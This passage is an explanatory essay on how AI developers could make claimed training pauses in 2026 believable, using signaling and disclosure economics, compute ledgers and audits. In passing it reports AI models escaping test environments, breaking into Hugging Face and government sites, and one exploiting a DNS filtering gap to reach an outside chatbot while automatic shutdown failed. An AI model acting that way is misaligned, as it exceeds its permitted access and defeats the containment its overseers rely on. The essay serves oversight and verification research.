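# Voluntary disclosures that could make an AI developer's pause believable

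## What a pausing developer claims, and what outsiders could check in 2026

In a training pause, an AI developer declares that it is stopping a specified kind of training for a specified time. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, announced several pauses, most of them after their models had broken out of test environments and reached other people's computers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI offered its first pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development".

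Hardly anyone outside the companies could see the pauses happen. A large developer trains its models and serves its customers from the same buildings, often on the same kind of chips. When training stops, the chatbot keeps answering customers, and the developer can move the freed chips straight to other work. From outside, a company that has paused can therefore look the same as one that only claims to have. To tell them apart, outsiders need the developer to disclose evidence that a company still training would find hard to produce.

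### Chips, training and serving

AI developers do their heavy calculation on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs and TPUs. A cluster is many accelerators linked fast enough to work on one job. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in chip-hours (one accelerator running for one hour) or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

An invented company, the example developer, gives a feel for the sizes. It has 200,000 accelerators. Each does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and draws 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, so the whole fleet draws 300 megawatts. Before its pause, 40% of the chips (80,000) work on training. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so a real six-week stop to all training removes

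80,000 × 1,008 ≈ 81 million chip-hours,

which at 3,600 seconds an hour comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company switches those 80,000 chips off, its power draw falls from 300 to 180 megawatts. If it gives them to customers instead, the draw may barely move. Freed chips can find work quickly: in September 2026, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, demand for OpenAI's new Astra model was straining the company's compute so badly that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

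Training has stages, and the 2026 pauses each covered only some of them. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns from large amounts of data, and a single job occupies a large part of a cluster for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Inference means running a finished model without changing it, to answer a customer or to do the company's own work.

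RL is the training stage that makes a pause hard to check, because the model has to run to make its attempts. A cluster doing RL therefore spends much of its time on the same kind of calculation as a cluster answering customers. The RL cluster also adjusts the model, but nobody can see that from outside the building.

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its first pause. It had paused for two reasons. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for responding as models become more dangerous. Fortune noted that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

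In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described several stops of different sizes:

- a two-week pause in RL training on "our latest models intended for deployment";
- a hold on its largest planned frontier RL run, still in force on 18 August;
- a stop, straight after the Hugging Face break-in, to research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, some of which soon resumed under new controls;
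- a continuing stop to many Astra and hacking-related workloads, until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.

Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did the Astra training that already met the new security standard. As worded, the two-week pause did not cover RL on models that OpenAI did not intend to deploy, RL on older models, or any pretraining. Finding RL in progress at an OpenAI data center during those two weeks would therefore not have disproved the company's claim.

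OpenAI did not say when its two-week RL pause began or ended. On 7 August it told a reporter that it was pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report from September, dated the first halt to July. By 18 August OpenAI was writing about the RL pause in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it only after it had ended. For the large run on hold, OpenAI gave conditions (validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment) but no date.

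The post's only compute figure is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. That figure describes the safeguards' ongoing compute use, and nobody can work out from it how many accelerators the pause left idle or for how long. OpenAI published no count of chips, chip-hours, FLOP or megawatts with the pause, and named no outside body that had confirmed the pause. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving figures, and that it intended to involve external organizations later.

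### Anthropic's paused environments

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had first responded that it did not need such a pause, because its guardrails prevented the behavior that might call for one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been pausing some training too.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks for a score. The pause followed three incidents, made public on 30 July, in which Claude models accessed real computer systems without permission during hacking evaluations. Anthropic had also halted some hacking evaluations. When it published the post on 31 August, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk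 environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

Anthropic gave no start date, no end date and no estimate of how much of its RL counted as "higher-risk", so the share could be a twentieth or a half. It planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but METR was to examine the incidents, not the pause. In the same post, Anthropic called for industry-wide pacing that "should be legible and verifiable", a standard it applied to coordination between companies and governments. It described its own pause as an internal decision and offered outsiders no means of verifying it.

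The post also shows how easily a freeze on changes could be mistaken for a pause in training. In April Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. During such a freeze, a company can in principle keep training on the existing environments.

### OpenAI's stop after 20 September

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model working on a research question in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until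 someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI announced the wider pause five days later, on Friday 25 September. Unlike the August pause, it covered all of training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. The company said it would never restart the run in question and would begin a new one with more alignment work. Everything else would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing. In the statement Condon quoted, the company put the condition more loosely: it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

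北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, reported that OpenAI's pause affected only internal research and that ChatGPT and the paid API ran as normal. Four days into the pause, OpenAI released a new model, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). The release is consistent with a training pause, since the company may have finished training the model beforehand. But this also means outsiders can tell little about whether a developer is training now from its model releases, which are its most visible activity.

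The length of the stop depends on whether it is counted from the escape or from the announcement. On 23 October, 33 days after the escape and 28 days after the announcement, OpenAI said that it had resumed training. Le Recul counted from the announcement, on 25 September. The five-day difference matters for a check on compute. If the example developer had stopped all its training until 23 October, 63 million chip-hours would be missing over 33 days, or 54 million over 28 days.

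Le Recul noted on 1 October that OpenAI had set no date for restarting training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* both reported that OpenAI announced the restart on Friday 23 October, the date on OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. No earlier announcement has come to light. OpenAI said it had already resumed training, so the date of the announcement shows only that training resumed by that day. OpenAI's condition for resuming was its own confidence in the safeguards, which it could meet without telling anyone.

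OpenAI accounted for the escape to the minute, and outsiders could check parts of the other incidents that surfaced the same week because the agents had left traces on other people's machines. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found apparent OpenAI agents trying to break into a Department of Education website, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could itself say that the agents had accessed nothing private. The pause was harder to check, because a stopped training run leaves no traces on anyone else's machines. The reports by Condon and TechSpot contain no figure for the compute or power that the pause freed, and no outside confirmation that training had stopped. OpenAI's October post dealt mainly with containment: offline training environments, layers of isolation, and what its own models found when the company had them attack the boundaries.

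### Anthropic's delay from November to January

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January". He called this a delay because he considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". It is still a declared stop to one kind of training for a stated time. The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

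The delay applies to the pretraining of one model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that all current versions of Claude stayed on sale, and *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Along with the delay, it promised an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into more capable successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as a first step towards a speed limit. The wait would be even harder to observe than the delay, since it concerns what Anthropic's own researchers do with a model that already exists.

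Amodei gave only the months, so pretraining could have been due at any point from 1 to 30 November. When the public heard about the delay, it could have been anywhere from new to four weeks old. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay past January if safety progress by then was not good enough.

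Within hours, a user called Archimedes commented on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asking whether there was any way to know that the pause was not "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training stages anyway. Those who replied discussed motives and offered no observations. They said that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain by faking a pause, and that somebody inside would probably blow the whistle.

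Archimedes' worry applies more strongly to a delay than to OpenAI's stops. Halting RL that is already running causes a change on a particular day, which outsiders can detect by comparing measurements with a baseline from before that day. But if a company postpones a run that has not begun, its clusters may look the same in November as they did in October. Because a claim of delay is about what would otherwise have happened, an outsider checking it would want Anthropic's plans from before the decision, such as the planned start date and the block of accelerators reserved for the run, and a record of what those accelerators did instead.

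Anthropic made no such material public on 30 November. The paragraph in which Amodei announced the delay gives the two months, the minimum length and the reasons, but no number of accelerators, no site and no planned quantity of compute. ABC News and Lotz covered the essay that day, and neither reported any outside confirmation. Anthropic already had experience giving outsiders access. Evaluators were working inside the company, and a few weeks earlier METR had reviewed its internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. That estimate concerned the speed of progress and was published before the delay was public. A similar visit in December could have examined the pause instead.

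### Four disclosures and who would want them

A developer could support its claim to have paused with four kinds of evidence, alone or together. It could publish a compute account, a statement of all the accelerators it controls and what each one was used for over the period. It could release electricity records, which come at least partly from meters that someone else reads. It could give outsiders access to its clusters' telemetry, the records that machines automatically produce of jobs, chip activity and network traffic. And it could commission an auditor's statement, a signed conclusion by an outside body that has examined the developer's records or systems.

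Different audiences want different kinds of evidence, and rivals have the most immediate use for it. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competing labs, Siddiqui reported. A competitor considering such an offer has to decide whether to stop its own training, and Amodei calls six weeks a substantial loss in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It needs evidence quickly, above all of any restart, because otherwise it could stay paused while the other side trained. Telemetry would be the most useful evidence, but it is also what a developer least wants to show a competitor, since job records can reveal how the developer trains its models. Direct exchanges between rivals may also carry legal risk. The two chief executives' calls for a slowdown had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit,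 according to TechSpot. Rivals would more likely have to rely on electricity records and the word of an auditor whom both sides trust.

A developer can share secrets with a government that it cannot share with a rival. The government would have most use for confidential telemetry and a full, confidential account of the developer's compute, and it would care most about whether the developer had left out a site, a rented cluster or a foreign data center. It is unclear how much the US government wanted this information in 2026. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers. Amodei's proposals for legislation would create a firmer need for it. One would block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements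 in safety, and an agency enforcing that rule would have to be able to tell whether a company was training.

During a pause, a developer's expensive chips either earn money from customers or earn nothing. A compute account would show investors which, and an auditor's signature would give them a form of assurance they already know from company accounts. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after it became a listed company, and its shares closed up 15.9% that day, ABC News reported. One day's price does not show what shareholders thought of the delay, since the essay also covered much else and markets move for many reasons. But such announcements now reach investors who could lose money if a pause turned out to be false.

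Members of the public cannot read telemetry and have little reason to trust a table of chip-hours that the developer drew up itself. They depend mainly on journalists and independent researchers to read the evidence for them, using published electricity records or an auditor's plain conclusion. They would also benefit from knowing the exact dates on which a pause begins and ends, which a developer can state without a meter or an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic both left these dates out in August 2026.

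## How to tell a disclosure that is costly to fake from cheap talk

A developer can publish false dates for a pause as easily as true ones. How much an outsider can learn from a disclosure depends on how much harder it would have been for the developer to produce if training had continued. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly as it applies to job applicants, sellers and company managers, and much of what they found is relevant to pauses.

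### When a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how employers could sensibly pay more for educated workers even if education taught them nothing useful. In Spence's model, employers cannot see which applicants are productive. But because productive people find studying easier, a degree can be hard enough that only they find the higher wage worth the effort. Employers can then rely on the degree as a signal of productivity.

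In the case of a pause, the honest sender has stopped training and the dishonest one is still training but says it has stopped. Let B be what a developer gains if outsiders believe it, and let C_honest and C_liar be what the two kinds of developer must spend to produce the evidence. The evidence separates them when

C_honest < B < C_liar.

A developer that has really paused will not produce the evidence if doing so costs more than it gains from being believed. If developers that are still training can fake the evidence for less than they would gain from being believed, they will produce it too, and outsiders will learn nothing from it.

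Suppose that being believed is worth $100 million to the example developer, and that an hour on one accelerator sells for $2. Both figures, like the company, are invented. The developer might first try to prove its pause by switching off the 80,000 accelerators it had used for training. If it has really paused, it could have sold that time to customers, so it gives up 81 million chip-hours at $2 each, or about $160 million. If it is still training, it can switch off the same chips and rent 80,000 others elsewhere, which also costs about $160 million. Neither kind of developer would do this if being believed were worth $100 million, and both would if it were worth $200 million, so the shutdown doesn't show whether the pause is real.

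Now suppose the developer opens all its sites and job records to inspectors, at a cost of $5 million. To keep training, a dishonest developer has to rent accelerators that the inspectors do not know about, from an owner who charges $4 a chip-hour to keep quiet. It can rent out its own freed chips for $2 an hour, so hiding the training costs a net $2 on each of 81 million chip-hours. With the inspection, the total is about $165 million. Since 5 < 100 < 165, the inspection separates the honest developer from the dishonest one. But this result depends on how much the owner charges for secrecy. At only 50 cents above the $2 rate, the dishonest developer would pay about $45 million in all and come out ahead.

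A good disclosure therefore costs an honest developer little and a dishonest one a lot. The dishonest developer may also have to reckon with getting caught, so its cost has two parts:

C_liar = F + p × L,

where F is what it spends on the forgery, p is the probability that somebody exposes it, and L is what it then loses. In the inspection example F did all the work. For other disclosures F is close to zero, and everything depends on p and L.

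### When costless statements still inform

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the case in which F, p and L are all zero. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send, true or false, and that nobody can check. In the paper's model, a sender who knows some fact talks to a receiver, who then acts. If both want the same action, the sender can convey the fact exactly. If they want very different actions, the receiver does best to ignore the sender. In between, the sender can convey the fact only roughly.

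The standard version of the model fits a pause fairly well. Suppose a developer has stopped some share of its training, with every share from none to all equally likely, and a rival wants to cut its own training by the same share. The developer wants the rival to cut by 10 percentage points more than that. If the rival took exact figures at face value, the developer would always add 10 points, so the rival can't trust exact figures. But it can believe two rougher messages: "we stopped less than 30%" and "we stopped more than 30%". The rival responds to the first by cutting 15% and to the second by cutting 65%, the midpoint of each range. A developer that stopped 20% wants the rival to cut by 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it does best to tell the truth. If the developer wants the rival to cut by at least 25 points more than the rival wants to, cheap talk can't inform the rival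 at all.

A costless statement is believable if the speaker would want listeners to believe it only if it were true (Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, *Cheap Talk*, 1996). A claim to have paused usually doesn't meet this condition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the leading developers in the summer of 2026 might all have been safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slowed alone risked commercial and technological defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company is better off if its rival stops, whether it stops too or keeps going. A company that hopes its rival will match a pause therefore wants the rival to believe it has paused, whether or not it has.

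Disclosures are more believable when they admit the limits of a pause. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it also disclosed that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported. A company trying to look more restrained than it was would have had no reason to invent that, although customers and investors may want to hear that work is continuing. Even so, outsiders have more reason to trust the August post's statement that this work continued than its statement that the major run was paused.

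### Evidence that the sender can hold back but not alter

Some checkable evidence, such as a utility's meter reading, is neither cheap talk nor a costly signal in Spence's sense. An honest developer can easily show the reading, and a dishonest one cannot get the reading it wants without bribing the utility or actually cutting its power use. Otherwise, the developer can choose only whether to show it, so the important question is what outsiders should conclude when it shows them nothing.

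Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a party's silence should count heavily against it. For example, five developers might all announce a pause but cut their training compute by 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. Each has a record of its own cut, which it can disclose or withhold but cannot alter. Outsiders know the five figures but not which developer made which cut.

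If all five developers stay silent, outsiders can only assume each made the average cut, 50%. The developers that cut 100% and 75% do better by showing their records. The remaining three average 25%, so the one that cut 50% now shows its record too. The last two average 12.5%, so the developer that cut 25% does the same. Only one developer is still silent, and outsiders can infer that it cut nothing. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for real pauses, nobody would need to force developers to disclose.

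A developer may stay silent about a real cut in training if disclosing its record would help its rivals. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) considers managers who face this problem. Suppose five developers cut their training by 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, and outsiders give each one a point of credit for every percentage point they believe it cut. Suppose also that disclosing the record would show rivals how the developer trains its models, which does as much harm as losing 30 points. The developers that cut 100% and 75% still disclose, because they end up with 70 and 45 points. The developer that cut 50% would end up with only 20, so it stays silent along with the last two, and outsiders credit all three with their average of 25. Outsiders then can't distinguish the developer that halved its training from the one that cut nothing.

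Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, found that unraveling can also fail, even when disclosure is free, if outsiders don't know whether the sender has any evidence to show. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a developer never kept usable records. A silent developer might then be hiding a bad figure, or it might have paused completely and be unable to prove it. With the same five possible cuts, each equally likely, outsiders would credit a silent developer with a cut of about 39%. Developers whose records show a cut of 25% or nothing would therefore stay silent and get more credit than they deserve.

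A developer that has really paused can address both problems. It can show sensitive records to an auditor in confidence, which lowers the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model. It can also announce before the pause which records it will keep. Outsiders then know that the evidence exists, so the developer can't withhold it and pass for a company that might have none.

How much a developer's silence counts against it depends on what it withholds. OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked when its slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). A start date would teach rivals nothing about training methods, and a company that orders a pause presumably knows when it did so. Neither Verrecchia's explanation nor Dye's fits, so the silence counts against OpenAI, but only somewhat, because Reuters published the story on the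 day of the announcement and the company may have had legal reasons for caution after a break-in at another firm. OpenAI's silence about how many accelerators the pause freed is easier to excuse, since rivals would like to know how much compute it gives to each kind of training.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists face a similar problem when judging governments' threats and promises. James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways a leader can make a statement believable. The leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or the leader can tie hands by making a public commitment, so that voters at home will punish the leader for backing down later. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

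A pausing developer that leaves its accelerators idle is sinking costs. This would show outsiders that the developer badly wants them to believe it, but not that it has stopped training, because it could be renting chips elsewhere, as in the $160 million example.

To bind itself, a developer would publish the first and last day of the pause, name the training runs it covers, and promise to provide records by a certain date. A developer that keeps such promises loses nothing by making them, but they bind it only if others can see when it breaks them. OpenAI made its autumn restart conditional on its own confidence in its safeguards, so hardly any restart could have counted as a breach. Anthropic made a firmer commitment by postponing pretraining until January. Starting the run in December would clearly have broken that commitment, although outsiders had no way to see whether it had started.

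Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They described four kinds of costly signal, which a pausing developer could use as follows:

- Tying hands: it commits itself in public to exact dates, and pays if it breaks them.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the start and cannot get the money back, for example by building separate meters into its data centers.
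- Installment costs: it goes on paying for as long as the commitment lasts, for example by publishing an account of its chips every month.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start but can recover the money later, for example by building a job-tracking system that also helps it to schedule its own work.

In one case the CSET report discusses, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. The report treated the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost. Anyone could see that Claude was not on sale, although outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that it could have been. With the pretraining delay of 2026, outsiders had to take the company's word both that it would otherwise have started the run and that it had not started it.

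### Four questions to ask of any disclosure

An outsider who wants to estimate F, p and L for a real disclosure can ask:

1. Who produced the record? If the developer wrote it, one company can forge it alone. If a utility, a landlord or an auditor wrote it, the forger needs help from somebody who has a reputation and perhaps a license to lose.
2. What would forging it take? The answer should be in dollars, chips, people and weeks. It should include the cost of leaving the record accurate and moving the training to a place that the record does not cover.
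3. Who would notice? The outsider should look for particular people who would see the discrepancy in the course of their work and who could tell somebody.
4. What would the forger lose? It might lose customers, staff, investors or the trust of rivals, and in some cases it would face legal penalties.

The last two questions should be considered together, because a large loss can make up for a small chance of exposure. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, discusses how a government could check that companies were using most of their compute to serve customers. The group preferred auditors with extensive access inside the companies, who could confirm that work labeled as customer inference was accurately labeled. But it thought that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. In the formula,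 a 75% chance of losing $200 million and a 10% chance of losing $1.5 billion each add $150 million to the cost of lying. Either would deter the example developer from a lie worth $100 million, if it believed the figures.

The outsider uses the answers to the four questions to estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the pause is real than if it is not. They then multiply their earlier odds that the pause is real by this ratio to get their updated odds.

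For example, suppose an outsider thinks a pause is as likely to be real as fake. An engineer then visits one cluster, on a day agreed in advance, and finds no training job. The chance of that result is 95% if the pause is real, allowing for mistakes, and 60% if it is fake, because the developer had time to move the job. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the outsider's confidence that the pause is real from 50% to 61%. If the engineer had instead arrived unannounced at every site, a fake pause might have had only a 5% chance of passing, because the developer would have found it far harder to prepare. The same finding would then have a likelihood ratio of 19 and raise the outsider's confidence to 95%.

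The likelihood ratio of a disclosure is the probability that a developer would make it after pausing, divided by the probability that a developer would make it without pausing. If the ratio is 1, the disclosure is no evidence of a pause, however impressive it looks. Silence is evidence against a pause, with a ratio below 1, whenever a developer that had paused would have been more likely to speak than one that had not.

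### Whether the 2026 pauses were costly

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their pauses as a sacrifice. OpenAI pointed to delayed research, and Amodei to the narrow gaps between American companies. According to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei also wrote that those companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the largest lead he thought usual.

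In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. It describes every company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories know the industry from inside, so the statement is some evidence of that pressure, but it is about slowing down in general and doesn't estimate what a company would lose by pausing for a few weeks.

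OpenAI's pause also came at an awkward time. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that some OpenAI investors had hoped for faster growth than the company's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion showed. Anthropic had disclosed more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the same quarter. Altman said the pause would affect OpenAI's more distant releases, though the company still expected to release a new model soon.

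Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after it announced the delay, according to Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. If they had, the price should have fallen. But Nolan also noted weekend rumors, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

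The rise is better evidence about B, the gain from being believed, than about the cost of the pause. If investors reward a company for announcing a delay, it profits whether or not the delay is real. The company may also gain recruits. Amodei wrote that many of the people who joined Anthropic did so because of some responsible practice it was known for. If a pause attracts staff in the same way, an honest developer recovers part of the pause's cost, and a dishonest one has another reason to fake a pause. The more a company stands to gain from being believed, the stronger the evidence outsiders should ask for.

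In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thought slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The figure is probably so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one pretraining run and did not stop its research and development. By comparison, the group estimated that the 14-day wait Anthropic promised along with the delay would put off the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, if the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

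Amodei and Lifland measured different things. A company can release its next model six weeks late and lose customers to a rival, while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. So the AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days does not refute the claim that the delay hurt Anthropic commercially. But that estimate is only 5 to 7% of six weeks, which makes it hard to describe the delay as a sacrifice of six weeks' progress.

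A company may also sacrifice nothing by pausing, because it would have stopped anyway. Liu reported that some people online suspected AI companies might start using safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly, and noted that outsiders could hardly tell the difference. A company's past behavior does not settle the matter either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. Anthropic's delay probably set it back somewhat, but much less than a six-week stop to all its research would have.

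### A costly pause and a claim that is costly to fake

Even if Amodei is right that the delay was very expensive, outsiders still could not conclude that it was real. A company that announced a delay but kept training would avoid that expense and pay only to publish the announcement.

A high cost of pausing makes the bare claim harder to believe. Suppose a six-week pause costs the example developer $300 million and being believed is worth $100 million. A real pause leaves it $200 million worse off, so it will pause only if it values the added safety at more than that. If it fakes the pause and is believed, it gains $100 million without losing the $300 million. When Amodei and OpenAI stress how much a pause costs, they therefore give outsiders reason to ask for proof as well as to admire a real pause.

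A developer between two training runs might have nothing ready to train for six weeks, and so lose almost nothing by pausing. Its claim to have paused is still hard to fake if it lets inspectors arrive unannounced at all its sites. A rival deciding whether to stop its own training mainly needs to know that the developer has stopped. Someone who wants to know how much the developer cares about safety has to ask what it gave up.

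The bare announcements of 2026 do poorly on the first two of the four questions, because the companies wrote them and a false one would have taken no more work than a true one. They do better on the third, because engineers on the training teams would know if a run had gone ahead. By November, Anthropic also had outside evaluators with access much like that of its employees, though nobody had announced that the evaluators would check the delay. On the fourth, a company caught faking would lose the trust of staff, customers and governments, and Anthropic, now publicly traded, would also have had to answer to shareholders.

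Fear of a leak makes these announcements a little better than cheap talk. Suppose that every developer that pauses announces it, and that every developer still training wants to claim a pause, but fear of a leak stops half of them. An announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an outsider who thought a pause was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 67%. If fear of a leak stopped only one in ten, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the estimate should hardly change.

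Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work would be harder to fake than its delay, because the people transferred and their colleagues would know if it had not happened. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, before it began to move more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. But a company can move 100 people off its model-building teams and still start a pretraining run with those who remain, so even a confirmed transfer would be weak evidence of how the accelerators were used in December.

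## Publishing an account of computing use

If a compute account lists every accelerator and the hours add up, it leaves no room for a hidden training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such accounts. Companies would log every job, publish a breakdown of their compute every two weeks and let an outside auditor check it. The plan is meant for a lasting slowdown of AI research, but a developer trying to prove a six-week pause could follow much the same steps.

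### Listing the accelerators

The developer starts with a ledger of its chips, owned and rented, that lists each chip's site, type and the date it went into service. The example developer might own 140,000 accelerators at two sites and rent 60,000 from cloud companies. The ledger should also include easily forgotten chips, such as those waiting for repair, those still in crates and those a contractor runs for the developer. Omitting a chip harms the account more than mislabeling a job does, because nobody will ask what an unlisted chip was doing.

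Chips differ in speed, so the developer has to convert its chip counts to a common unit, usually the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion ratios too. Otherwise a developer could rate its newest chips too low, train on those, and make the training look smaller than it was.

The example developer should update the ledger every week, because a single count at the start of the pause would soon be out of date. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the example developer's fleet grew as fast as that spending, it would gain about 17%, or some 35,000 accelerators, over the six-week pause.

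The developer also has to decide whether to publish one total or a figure for each site. Outsiders can check a site's figure against the size of the building and the electricity it draws, but they can do little to check a company-wide total. But thieves and spies could use a list of sites to find targets. A developer could publish totals by country and give the full list to an auditor or a government in confidence. The list matters a great deal for a pause because the obvious way to cheat is to leave a site off it.

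### Recording a baseline

A developer that reports no training during its pause has shown little if it was hardly training before. It therefore needs to publish a baseline that covers much more than the six weeks before the pause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that the training time of frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. On that trend, it expected runs to last about nine months by around 2027, the point beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. A six-week baseline could easily fall between two runs or entirely inside one. A year of weekly figures would show both the busy and the quiet periods.

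A long baseline is also harder to manipulate. A developer planning a pause could run extra training in the last few weeks before it to make the drop look bigger, but this would barely change a yearly average. To rule out later editing, the developer can deposit the records with an outsider before it announces the pause. If it doesn't want to hand them over yet, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string, which won't match if the developer has changed even one figure.

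OpenAI's pauses of 2026 followed break-ins and escapes, so there was no time to start collecting a baseline. A developer therefore has to keep these records routinely, whether or not it expects to pause. If it postpones a run, as Anthropic did, it would also have to keep its plan for that run.

### Dividing the chip-hours

Next the developer divides the hours among training, experiments, inference and idle time. Here is what the example developer might publish, in millions of chip-hours:

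| Use | Six weeks before the pause | Six weeks of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 80.6 (40%) | 0 |
| Experiments | 40.3 (20%) | 40.3 (20%) |
| Inference | 66.5 (33%) | 110.9 (55%) |
| Idle | 14.1 (7%) | 50.4 (25%) |
| Total | 201.6 | 201.6 |

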